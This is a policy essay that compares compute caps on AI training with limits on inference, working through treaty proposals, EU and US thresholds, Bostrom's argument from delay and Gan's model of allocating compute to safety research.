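# Why limits on running AI cost present benefits in ways that caps on training do not

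## What a training cap restricts and what an inference limit restricts

Most proposals to slow AI development by international agreement limit compute, the computing work that AI chips do, because officials can count chips and arithmetic far more easily than they can judge what software is able to do. These proposals usually target training, the computation that produces a new model or changes an existing one. A few would also limit inference, which is running a finished model to get output. The argument for treating the two differently is that a limit on inference takes away part of what doctors, scientists and firms use now, while a cap on training withholds models nobody has yet. How well this argument holds depends a lot on the specific limit, because very different rules are called "inference limits".

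### Counting the work

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a program that combines them with text. The text is split into tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Developers begin with pre-training, in which chips process trillions of tokens and repeatedly adjust the parameters so that the model predicts the next token a little better. Post-training follows and usually takes less compute. It turns the text predictor into an assistant or a programmer, for example, and can continue long after the model's release. During inference, the parameters stay fixed. The model takes in a question, produces one token, adds it to the text and produces the next.

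The unit of computation is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as a multiplication. As a rule of thumb, inference takes about 2 FLOP per token for each active parameter, because each one is used in one multiplication and one addition. Active parameters are those the model uses for a given token, which in many large models are only a fraction of the total. Training takes about three times as much computation per token, because the chips must also calculate how to adjust each parameter. The rule underestimates the computation for very long texts, where processing each token in relation to earlier ones adds more.

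A model with 100 billion active parameters uses 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, or 2 × 10^14 FLOP for a 1,000-token answer. Nvidia's H100, a common reference chip, performs about 10^15 FLOP per second at its full rated speed, so the answer takes one chip a fifth of a second. Training the same model on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP, as much as 45 billion such answers.

A rule can cap a training run with a single compute total because the run ends. Inference continues for as long as people use the model, so a limit on it must also specify a period, a user, a system, or a speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

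### What the law counts now

Existing law sets compute thresholds for training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. This presumption brings extra duties for the developer but doesn't prohibit anything. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, until President Trump revoked it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares these two regimes with Britain's code of practice for frontier AI, which has no statutory force and uses comparable benchmarks. It finds that none of the three addresses inference, so no duty under them depends on how much anyone runs a model. The comparison leaves out US state laws, so it doesn't show that the same is true of all American law.

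The EU's training threshold, which dates from 2023, may change. The Commission has the power to amend it, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update. Tens of models were about to cross the threshold, and the Commission had not committed to a change, even though the rules were to become enforceable in August. Such an update would change the training threshold but still not count the compute used for inference.

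The uncounted part is large. In *I/O 2026* (2026), a post from its May developer conference, Google reported processing more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month. Many of those tokens surely go through smaller models, but if all of them went through the 100-billion-parameter model above, Google would use 10^25 FLOP on inference about every 12 hours.

### What the treaty proposals would ban

Treaty drafters go further than legislators and propose outright bans. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them deal mainly with verification, meaning how countries could check on one another, and leave the thresholds open. The other four set numbers:

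- Al Ramiah and colleagues, in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025);
- Miotti and colleagues, in *A Narrow Path* (2025);
- the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who argues for his limits in *How to not build AGI* (2025);
- the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. Its draft is the work of Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

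| Proposal | Training: banned above | Training: licensed or monitored above | Speed: banned above | Speed: licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training | 10^22 FLOP | no cap | 16 H100s, about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | no figure | no cap | no figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^17 FLOP/s |
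| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^18 FLOP/s |

All four proposals ban training runs above a certain size, though their thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand. Only two put a hard cap on speed, measured in FLOP/s, and even such a cap may not be aimed at inference, because it also limits how quickly someone could finish a forbidden training run. A cluster of chips at Miotti's limit of 10^19 FLOP/s would need more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP. Scher and colleagues give this reason for their figure of 16 H100s, since an illegally large run would be too slow to be practical on any smaller, unmonitored cluster.

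Their draft is the strictest of the four on training, and it shows most clearly what a training cap leaves unrestricted. It defines training as any process that optimises a model's parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24, so the ban would have covered models of a kind that companies were already making. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to report the run beforehand, use only techniques on an approved list and get written consent from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Below 10^22, which 16 H100s reach in about a week, anyone could train freely.

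The separate post-training threshold of 10^23 FLOP applies to existing models. Any further training of a model older than the agreement counts as post-training, whatever the developer calls it. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above the 10^24 threshold, and many of them were open-weight (anyone can download the weights and run them). Scher and colleagues concede that nobody could stop people using these, though a treaty could stop large changes to them. A hospital or software firm would therefore keep the models it had before the treaty was signed, but those models would improve very little afterwards. Under the draft agreement, a technical body could authorise exceptions for larger runs in areas such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

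The draft doesn't cap how much people run existing models, partly because controls on inference would be more invasive. But it would require every cluster larger than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility, where inspectors would check whether the chips were running old models or training new ones. The drafters expect better monitoring hardware to allow greater use of the chips later, which suggests that the cruder early checks would also prevent some inference.

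### Four kinds of inference limit

A ceiling on total use limits the combined inference of a country, or of the world. It has no effect while demand stays below it, but once demand exceeds it, some use has to go, and whose use goes depends on prices, queues or officials. This is rationing, and it can affect even a person who asks one question a day. A ceiling that starts above demand can become binding as demand grows. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reported that traffic through Google's API, which other firms' software uses to call its models, rose 40% in three months. At that rate, a government that froze inference at today's level would be rationing growth within weeks, even if it didn't intend to reduce anyone's use.

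A limit can instead take the form of an allowance per person or firm. Aguirre describes a version called metered inference, in which chips are licensed for a set amount of work, measured in time, FLOP or tokens, and the user needs new permission when it runs out. Whom this hurts depends on how much they use AI, which varies enormously. More than 375 of Google's cloud customers each processed over a trillion tokens in twelve months, while somebody who uses 10,000 tokens a day with a chatbot uses fewer than four million in a year. An allowance of a billion tokens a year would not restrict that person, but each of the 375 firms would use it up in about nine hours. Some of those firms presumably sell services to the public, so part of the shortage would still reach ordinary users.

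A speed cap restricts how fast a single system may run but not how many systems there are, so in principle total use can still grow without limit.

A limit on purpose allows inference only for listed uses or licensed users. Its effect depends more on what is listed than on the amount of inference, so someone whose purpose isn't listed loses access even if they wanted to use very little.

### Aguirre's speed cap as a test case

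Of these four, the speed cap looks the least harmful to ordinary use, and Aguirre's is a good one to test because it includes a number and a definition. It is meant to address inference scaling, in which developers get better results from a finished model by running it for longer or in more copies. In Ansari's hypothetical example, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a system that samples many answers and reasons at length. A training cap could miss such a system, which is why someone worried about superintelligence would want a second limit.

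At 10^20 FLOP/s, the model with 100 billion active parameters could produce

10^20 ÷ (2 × 10^11) = 5 × 10^8,

or 500 million tokens a second. That is the output of about 100,000 H100s at full rated speed. A conversation running at 50 tokens a second, faster than most people read, uses 10^13 FLOP/s, so the cap has room for ten million of them at once. A model with a trillion active parameters would get a tenth of that, 50 million tokens a second. The figure also assumes that the chips do useful arithmetic all the time. If a regulator counted rated speed instead of work done, the real output would be lower, because chips that serve users seldom reach their rating.

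On these numbers the cap seems to spare ordinary use entirely, provided it applies to one system at a time, though its wording is less settled than the number. Aguirre's *Compute accounting technical details*, an appendix to the same essay, defines the rate as the compute that goes into the next output in a series, divided by the time between outputs. The compute behind an output includes every calculation that could have changed it. One stranger's chat with a model has no effect on another's, so on a strict reading each conversation is its own series, at about one ten-millionth of the limit. To reach the cap, somebody would have to set millions of copies to work on one problem and let them read each other's results, which is more or less what Aguirre fears.

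In the same appendix, Aguirre then approximates the figure for a model running at a steady rate by the total speed of the cluster that runs it. For a cluster that serves a million unrelated users, this approximation differs greatly from the figure under the definition. Even under this approximation, the harm to users would be small, because a company could divide its customers among several clusters and keep each one under 10^20 FLOP/s. Applying the limit to each cluster also fits well with one of the ways Aguirre suggests of enforcing a speed limit, which is to restrict which chips may connect to which.

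On a third reading, the cap would restrict ordinary use. A later table of risk tiers prohibits "any model" that exceeds 10^20 FLOP/s, and a regulator could take that to mean all copies of the model together, wherever they run. Rijo put Google's API traffic in October 2026 at nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, or about 530 million a second. Google spreads that traffic over models of different sizes, but if it all went through the 100-billion-parameter model, API traffic alone would already be at the cap. Counting by company would be stricter still, because Google's total of 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month comes to about 1.2 billion a second, more than twice what the cap would allow at that model size. Nothing in Aguirre's definitions points to a count by company. The definition by series is the most careful of the three wordings and best fits the purpose, so it seems fair to read the proposal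 as a cap that leaves ordinary use alone. But a treaty that copied the number without that definition could end up limiting total use.

Enforcement also narrows the difference between the two. In Aguirre's worked example, any fast-connected cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s, a hundredth of the cap, would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. Whoever controls that permission to enforce a speed cap could equally use it to meter each customer's use or limit total computation.

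## The argument that the two differ, premise by premise

Written out in full, the case for treating a training cap differently from an inference limit has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A trained model is a finished asset, which stays usable after training ends.
2. People benefit from a model only when somebody runs it.
3. A training cap leaves existing models running.
4. A binding inference limit, meaning one set below what people would otherwise use, displaces some use from its first day.
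5. So only an inference limit takes away benefits that people already have.

The conclusion covers only benefits people already have, so it does not establish which limit does more harm in total. A training cap that prevented the discovery of a good drug could easily do more harm than an inference limit that stopped people from generating birthday poems.

Premise 2 is also a little too strong. If a model goes offline, a firm that used it to write payroll software keeps the software, and a chemist keeps the list of promising molecules it found. An inference limit stops new results but doesn't take away old ones. However, nearly all the benefit of a translation service or a telephone helpline comes from new results.

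### A formula for the two losses

Let the benefit that people get from AI at time t be

B(t) = Q(t) × V(C(t)).

Q is the quality of the available models, C is the compute used to run them, and V converts that compute into useful work. V is zero when C is zero, which is premise 2 in symbols. V rises with C, but more and more slowly, assuming people short of compute give up their least valuable uses first.

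A training cap limits future Q. It leaves existing models unchanged, so the loss is zero on the day it takes effect. The loss grows as the models developers would have built increasingly outperform the ones they are allowed to build. An inference limit below present use lowers C immediately, so its loss starts above zero. That loss also grows, because C would otherwise have kept rising and better and better models would have done the missing work.

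To compare the two, suppose that without a cap, quality would double every year and inference compute would grow 3.4-fold. Suppose also that V is the square root of C, so that four times the compute does twice the good. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the world's inference capacity grows 3.4-fold a year. The other two assumptions are invented to make the arithmetic possible.

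| Share of benefit lost, compared with no limits | Day one | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training cap that holds quality at today's level | 0% | 50% | 75% | 88% |
| Inference frozen at today's amount | 0% | 46% | 71% | 84% |
| Inference cut to half of today's amount | 29% | 62% | 79% | 89% |

On day one only the cut costs anything, as the argument predicts. But the freeze costs nothing on day one either, so in this respect it resembles the training cap more than it resembles the cut. (Individuals could still lose from a freeze, if new users crowded them out.)

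After the first day, the ranking depends on the invented numbers. If quality grew by only 20% a year, the loss from the training cap would be 17% after one year and 42% after three, while the two inference rows would not change. So the formula supports a claim about when the losses begin, but not about which limit is worse in the long run.

The percentages also don't show that the total benefit under the cut returns to today's level after six months, because models keep improving. After that, people still benefit less than they would have without the cut, but no less than they do today. This recovery wouldn't happen under a treaty that limited both training and inference, unless running the existing models came to take less compute.

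C might even rise under a training cap, since chips that no longer train models can serve users instead. The think tank IFP proposes encouraging such a shift if automated AI research passes a threshold.

### If deployment counted towards the threshold

The difference between the two kinds of limit is easiest to see if a regulator counts training and inference compute together. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) discusses a rule that would count all the compute used to develop and deploy a model towards the threshold that makes it a regulated frontier model. Like Aguirre's speed cap, the rule targets inference scaling.

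Take the EU's 10^25 FLOP as the allowance, and the same model with 100 billion active parameters as before. At 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, the allowance covers

10^25 ÷ (2 × 10^11) = 5 × 10^13 tokens.

That much compute would last just under 12 hours at Google's rate of 1.2 billion tokens a second, and MIRI's threshold of 10^24 FLOP would last 70 minutes. Epoch AI thinks Google's figure very likely counts both input and output tokens.

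The allowance would last longer for the smaller models that carry much of Google's traffic. At Google's rate, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with 32 billion active parameters, would use up 10^25 FLOP in a day and a half, and a model with 3 billion would do so in 16 days. Each model's compute would also be counted separately. Still, any model that stays popular eventually reaches the threshold, which is generous for building a model but very small for running one.

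How much this would hurt users depends on what happens when a model crosses the threshold. In Caputo's version, as in the AI Act, the developer takes on extra duties, so users of a popular model might notice nothing. If crossing the threshold were banned, as in the treaty proposals, the operator would have to switch a popular model off within days of launch because so many people were using it. The treaty drafters avoid this by counting only training towards their totals.

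Even the milder version intrudes more on users than a rule about training does. Caputo imagines cloud companies watching for uses of inference that take more compute than training the model did, and reporting them unless the user is trusted or authorised. The regulator could then investigate what the compute was for. A rule about pre-training doesn't require this knowledge of customers, and its burden falls on a few large companies that can bear it.

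### How MIRI's draft relies on the distinction

Scher and colleagues base their draft treaty on the difference between making models and running them. They want to halt the advance of dangerous capabilities "while preserving access to current, safe AI applications". In their notes on inspections, they call running the existing versions of ChatGPT a legitimate use of chips. They also treat continued use of AI as an incentive to join, because only members could keep large clusters without risking a hostile response.

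Scher and colleagues considered harsher options, such as having governments destroy the world's AI chips. A country that later broke the agreement would then need much longer to build a superintelligence, since it would first have to make new chips. But they doubt that this delay would justify shutting off every AI chip, because they think inspectors can track chips and check their use. So the benefits of running AI today are an important consideration in their design.

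The other reason for the distinction is that limits on training are easier to police. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so an inspector who finds only slow cables in a data centre can conclude that its chips can run models but not train large ones. Checking that nobody is running an existing model for a dangerous purpose requires a person or program to look at the requests, because a request for help with a dangerous experiment uses the same chips and cables as a request for help with a harmless one. Ansari points out that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring training runs doesn't. AI companies already do some monitoring of queries, for example to catch people who want to make biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues are unsure how thorough it is.

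They therefore describe controls on inference as "more invasive" and hope to stop AI development before anyone needs them. They think governments would have to control inference as well as training in two situations. In the first, somebody has already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running. In the second, a model can do a substantial part of AI research, so it might find more efficient algorithms that make up for the restrictions on hardware.

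Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) argue more starkly in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that once dangerous systems exist, governments would have to focus on inference, and measures aimed at training would matter less. They add that regulating such systems after deployment may be impossible. One of their plans, for a world in which leaders act only after AI has done serious harm, would still work mainly by limiting training, but it might also have to restrict the use of existing models.

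This makes the promise of continued use depend on timing. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models didn't obviously seem capable enough for their use to bring superintelligence much closer. Models have improved a lot since then. If the models in use when a treaty takes effect do seem that capable, then by the drafters' own reasoning the treaty would have to control inference, and people would lose some of the use that the draft is meant to protect. Someone who accepts the argument for preferring training caps therefore has a reason to want them early.

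### Where the premises weaken

Premise 4 covers only limits that bind, and whether a limit binds depends on the supply of chips as well as on demand. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing roughly tenfold a year and the capacity to produce them 3.4-fold, though it calls its figures highly uncertain. When demand exceeds supply, prices rise or companies ration, as Anthropic has already done by reducing its customers' quotas at peak hours. If a chip shortage already makes a customer wait until the evening, a legal ceiling above what the chips can deliver doesn't make that customer worse off. A ceiling at ten times today's use would not bind for about a year if use grew as fast as demand, or for nearly two years if use grew only as fast as capacity.

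Efficiency gains also weaken the premise, at least for limits set in FLOP. If developers halve the computation needed for an answer of a given quality each year, a fixed limit allows twice as many answers as the year before. A limit set in tokens doesn't allow more answers in this way, because a smaller model uses just as many tokens per answer. Anyone who must limit inference therefore has a good reason to set the limit in FLOP.

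However, efficiency would have to improve very quickly to keep up with use. Google (2025) reported 980 trillion tokens a month in July 2025 and more than 1.3 quadrillion by October, and the figure reached 3.2 quadrillion by May 2026. A ceiling fixed at the compute Google used in July 2025 would have covered the traffic of May 2026 only if the average compute per token had fallen by a factor of 3.3 in ten months. That is possible, and Epoch AI thinks smaller and more efficient models arguably enabled such fast growth. But a fixed ceiling stays harmless only as long as efficiency keeps improving extremely fast.

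A training cap loosens for the same reason. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Their group, the MIRI Technical Governance Team, raised the possibility of a much faster rate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Models would therefore keep improving under a cap alone, and the 50% first-year loss in the example above is too high.

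MIRI considers this a defect in the cap, and the draft addresses it by restricting research on more efficient chips and better algorithms, for inference as well as training. Research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis could continue. The restrictions affect premise 3 because more efficient chips and algorithms would have made existing models cheaper to run. Hospitals and firms would keep their existing models but miss much of the fall in running costs they could otherwise expect.

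Other parts of the draft limit the supply of inference more directly. Its governing council, at first the United States and China, could restrict yearly production of AI chips to enough to replace old ones and modestly expand the stock. Where inspectors couldn't be sure what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off. The treaty's technical body could also reduce chips' FLOP/s to help inspectors distinguish inference from training. Scher and colleagues don't propose any of these measures as an inference limit, but if demand grew tenfold a year while the stock of chips grew modestly, they would soon have much the same effect. Premise 3 therefore holds for a training cap alone, but is much weaker for a treaty that includes everything needed to enforce one.

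Enforcement also depends on inspectors being able to tell training from inference, which they can do at present because the two leave different computational signatures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the signatures may become harder to separate as the two kinds of work converge. If they do, inspectors would have to allow some forbidden training or stop some permitted inference, and a treaty meant to prevent human extinction would presumably have them stop the inference.

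### Losing a benefit and never receiving it

Even where all four premises hold, the conclusion matters only if benefits that people "already have" are special in some way. Suppose a clinic uses a model that finds one tumour a month that its doctors would have missed, and an inference limit takes the model away. Suppose also that a training cap stops developers from building a better model, which would have found one more tumour a month at another clinic. The patients are equally ill in both cases. If only outcomes count, it doesn't matter that one clinic had its model and the other was still waiting, and the two rules differ only in how many tumours go unnoticed and when.

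Reliance is one reason to give the existing benefit more weight. The first clinic may have stopped paying a second doctor to read its scans, in which case losing the model leaves it worse off than if it had never had one. This extra harm would count even for someone who cares only about outcomes. Announcing the limit well in advance would reduce it, since the clinic would have time to hire the doctor back.

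A second reason is that people may have a claim to a service they have paid for or a model they have downloaded, while it is hard to see who could have a claim to a model that doesn't exist. Such a claim might justify compensation, but it doesn't obviously justify letting more patients die.

Existing benefits are also more certain than those an unbuilt model would have brought, because the clinic already knows what its model can do. But uncertainty is a reason to discount any benefit, whether or not somebody already has it, and the argument weakens as forecasts of future models improve.

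Suppose a developer plans to release a finished model on 1 July. Banning its use on 30 June withholds a benefit, while banning it on 2 July takes one away. Hardly anyone could come to rely on the model in a day, so it would be strange if the second ban were morally much worse than the first. A ban a year later could be much worse, because by then clinics would have reorganised their work around the model. On this view, the moral difference is real but grows gradually with reliance rather than appearing at release. The release probably matters a lot more politically, because people tend to mind a loss more than a missed gain of the same size, and those who lose the model on 2 July know they are affected.

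The earlier example of the halved allowance is a problem for anyone who thinks that only losses count. Six months after the cut, better models have restored the total benefit to its original level, although the gap between what people have and what they would have had without the limit keeps growing. Anyone who defends training caps on the grounds that they leave people no worse off than before must accept the same defense of the inference limit from the sixth month on, at least if the people who lost access are the ones who regain it.

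## Benefits that a training cap also takes away

A training cap could leave people worse off than they would have been without it, even if they are no worse off than before. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and better models might have saved some of them. If the models that a cap prevents would have averted only one death in a hundred, each year of delay would mean about 620,000 more deaths. Delay would also mean later discoveries and more expensive services, which are harder to measure.

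### The argument from delay

Bostrom (2026) makes a detailed version of this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Bostrom, a philosopher, has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, and he doesn't withdraw that warning in the paper. He compares humanity to a patient deciding whether to have a heart operation that might kill them, when they will die of heart disease without it.

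The numbers are large because Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would let medicine stop ageing. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Suppose that building superintelligence now would kill everyone with probability x. It would still raise life expectancy as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

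which holds for any x below 97%. The cut-off depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the same reasoning would allow a risk of at most one in three.

The choice is seldom between launching now and never launching, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while safety research lowers the risk. Roughly, waiting is worthwhile as long as each year lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than the share of people who die that year but would have survived if a launch had succeeded. Suppose a launch today carried a 20% risk and research removed a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Bostrom's basic formula then gives a best delay of about eight months. If research removed half of the remaining risk each year, the best delay would be two and a half years, and if it removed only 1%, it would be best to launch at once.

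These delays are short partly because the formula overstates the death rate. It converts 40 years of remaining life into a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, but 170,000 deaths a day is less than 0.8% of the world's population a year. With a rate of 0.75%, the best delay rises from eight months to eleven years. This overcorrects, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but the best delay in this example is probably still several years.

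In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, accepts that delay harms people alive today but still favours a good deal of restraint. The essay uses the 0.75% death rate and adds a 0.1% yearly chance that something other than AI, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroys civilisation. Carlsmith calculates that even if safe superintelligence eliminated both dangers, delay would be worth it as long as it lowered the risk from AI by about 0.1 percentage points a year, for someone who cares mainly about civilisation's survival, or about 1 percentage point a year, for someone who cares mainly about people now alive. Carlsmith thinks safety research could easily achieve this for a few years, though maybe not for decades, and criticises campaigners who would keep a ban in place until somebody proves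 AI safe, however much harm the delay does.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom rejects Bostrom's approach more completely. He objects that it leaves out future generations, who would never live if humanity went extinct. He also thinks Bostrom misjudges what living people want, and guesses that most of them would refuse a thousand-year life if it came with even a 1% chance of everyone dying. His third objection is that the approach doesn't mention consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a gamble.

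These are good reasons to accept a smaller risk than Bostrom's figures allow, but they don't make delay harmless. A long ban also raises a problem of consent, because some of the people who die during it would have wanted to take the chance. Bostrom considers only people now alive and leaves future generations for later work. In a preface to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he adds that an overall answer must also account for other important factors.

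A longer halt takes away more benefits. Scher and colleagues want their proposed halt to last until developers can build superintelligence safely, which they say could take decades. At today's death rate, about 14% of the people now alive would die during a 20-year halt. The true share would be higher because this group would be ageing, but nobody knows how many of these deaths better AI would have prevented.

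A halt would do less harm if existing models helped to reduce deaths while it lasted. Carlsmith counts this possibility in favour of slowing down, and it is also a reason to leave inference unrestricted. Bostrom doubts that AI just short of general human ability would lower death rates quickly, since new treatments have to pass clinical trials and then take years to reach most patients.

Bostrom's argument is also a reason to oppose training caps specifically. He expects safety research to go fastest once the dangerous system exists and researchers can test it, so he would build it quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it fully. A training cap would delay building it. The pause he favours is closer to an inference limit, though on a model that the public doesn't yet use. Such a limit withholds a future benefit, as a training cap does, because an inference limit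 takes away present benefits only when the model already has users.

### Updates, smaller models and cheaper answers

Some losses from a training cap affect models that people already use. A model's built-in knowledge stops at its last training, so a medical assistant that nobody may retrain gradually goes out of date as new drugs and guidelines appear. How far a cap restricts post-training therefore matters a lot to users.

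MIRI's limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of existing models would still allow the model with 100 billion active parameters to be trained on about 170 billion tokens, which is a great deal of medical text. This assumes that training takes about 6 FLOP per token for each active parameter. A hospital could also put new guidelines into the model's instructions without breaking any limit, since this doesn't change the parameters. The limit is more of an obstacle to broad improvement, such as a long course of reinforcement learning on millions of problems to make a model better at reasoning in general.

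The oversight that begins at 10^22 FLOP, or about 17 billion tokens for the same model, might deter specialised training that falls below the limit. The developer's report would have to include all the training code and data, and the treaty's technical staff would get supervised access to the data. This could be a serious obstacle for a hospital group that wanted to train on patient records, even though the draft includes protections against copying and disclosure. The possible exemption for medical technology might not help, because either the American or the Chinese government could veto it.

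A training cap can also keep existing services expensive. To serve more people with the same chips, developers often replace a large model with a smaller one of similar ability, which somebody first has to train. One common method, called distillation, uses the large model's answers as training material for the small one. If a model with 30 billion active parameters could match the one with 100 billion, each answer would take 70% less computation, and the same chips could serve more than three times as many people. But training the smaller model on 15 trillion tokens would take

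6 × (3 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP,

almost three times as much as MIRI would allow. The other three treaty proposals with numerical limits set their bans at 10^25 FLOP or higher, so they would permit this run. The loss therefore comes from a low cap rather than from training caps in general.

Better algorithms could make it possible to train the small model under MIRI's cap. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, this run would need only 9 × 10^23 FLOP a year later, just under the limit. But MIRI's restrictions on research would hinder such improvements. *Article VIII* of the treaty version that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* covers better methods of creating frontier models if they improve "the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use". An international body would classify this research as either controlled,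 in which case it would monitor the work, or banned, in which case nobody could conduct, fund, teach or publish it.

Some work on efficiency might continue. Scher and colleagues' definition of "methods used to create frontier models" excludes anything that leaves a trained model's parameters unchanged, so engineers could probably keep improving the software that distributes users' requests among chips, unless the treaty body later widened the definition. But the restrictions would still hold back better model designs and more efficient chips.

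Suppose that research would otherwise halve the computation needed per answer every year, and that a training treaty stopped this progress and froze the stock of chips. After three years, each chip would serve an eighth as many people as it could have. An inference limit that was fixed at today's FLOP but left research alone would by then allow eight times as many answers as today. So a training treaty with strict research controls could restrict use more than an explicit limit on inference.

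Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement "forgoes beneficial AI capabilities". They restrict the research because, without restrictions, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become powerful enough to be dangerous, and governments might be unable to monitor them all. This is a strong reason if the danger is as great as they believe, because an advance that lets a clinic run a good model cheaply may also help somebody train a dangerous one on fewer chips.

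### Gan's comparison of the two costs

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, measures both kinds of loss in the same unit. Gan asks where an AI laboratory should get the compute for extra safety research. Taking it from customers works much like an inference limit, while taking it from capability research, which makes models more powerful, delays future models as a training cap does.

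At the start of Gan's model, the laboratory devotes 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Its total compute doubles every six months. With these shares, it takes 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses top experts, at which point the frontier is "finished". The chance of losing control of AI along the way is 75%. Gan assumes the 18 months and the 75%, taking both from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

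The speed of capability research is proportional to the square root of its compute, so halving its share reduces the speed to about 71%. Because the laboratory's total compute keeps growing, the research would finish only four months late. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger. Customers' benefit is the quality of the models, which rises tenfold over the 18 months, multiplied by the square root of the compute that serves them.

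A regulator then tries to make catastrophe as unlikely as possible under two restrictions. No stage of development may come more than a year late, and customers may lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received in the 18 months, or about two months' worth. If the regulator increases the safety share only by taking from customers, at a constant rate, the customers' share falls from 45% to 35%, the safety share rises to almost 15%, and the chance of catastrophe drops to 58%. Doing most of the safety work early lowers that chance to 51%.

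Suppose the regulator wants one more percentage point of compute for safety. If it comes from customers, they lose services equal to 1.26% of the 18-month total. If it comes from capability research, customers keep all their compute but still lose in two ways. They lose 0.95% because better models arrive later. The laboratory also finishes its research about three days later, so customers wait longer for the compute this frees. They lose another 1.16% from that delay if they could use all of the freed compute, and less than 0.25% if they couldn't use a larger share than they had at the start.

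| Source of the extra point of compute | Services customers lose | Danger removed per unit of service lost (customers = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 1.26% | 1 |
| Capability research, if customers can later use all the freed compute | 2.11% | 0.74 |
| Capability research, if customers can later use no more than their original share | 1.18% | 1.33 |

On these assumptions, slowing research makes customers lose between 6% less and 68% more than taking the same compute from them directly would. This weakens the simple contrast between the two kinds of limit, since a limit that leaves customers all their chips can still hurt them more than one that takes some away.

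Slowing research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability. Taking one point of compute from research removes 25% more danger than taking it from customers. Whether this outweighs the difference in lost benefits depends on how much compute customers can use after the frontier is finished. Gan puts the break-even point at 63.5% of the laboratory's total. Slowing research is better if customers could use less than that. If they could use more, taking the extra compute from them now is better, because delay would keep them waiting for a large increase.

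The threshold is sensitive to several assumptions:

| Change to the baseline | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 63.5% |
| Research starts with 65% of compute | 97.4% |
| Research starts with 35% of compute | 46.6% |
| Research speed rises in full proportion to compute | 41.1% |
| Three quarters of safety learning needs no dedicated compute | 75.2% |
| Extra services lose value faster (fourth root instead of square root) | 239.9% |
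| Regulator may take three times as much from customers | 106.5% |

Safety research keeps at least 5% of compute, so customers can never have more than 95%. If the threshold is above 95%, slowing research therefore sacrifices less than reducing customers' share, whatever happens afterwards. A laboratory that already spends most of its compute on research loses little time when it gives up another percentage point. Customers who have already given up a lot would be hurt more by the same reduction. The length of the development period hardly matters, and neither does danger that continues after the frontier is finished.

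Gan applies the result to the accounts in Anthropic's stock-market filing. In the first half of 2026, at least 73% of the company's spending on compute went to uses other than serving paying customers. Under the model, if the research share is above 64%, it is better to take safety compute from research, even if customers could later use everything it frees. But the 73% also includes free users, the company's internal use and some safety work. If these made up more than nine percentage points, the capability research share would be below 64% and the answer could change. In 2025 the corresponding minimum was 62%, just below the 64% threshold.

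The finding still gives some support to restraint on research, because if this laboratory must find more compute for safety, taking it from research probably harms customers less than taking it from the services they use. However, Gan doesn't estimate how much harm a treaty would do. In the model, compute taken from research goes to safety work, which customers can't use. Under a training cap, the developer could give that compute to customers instead, as some proposals would require, which could offset some of the loss from weaker models.

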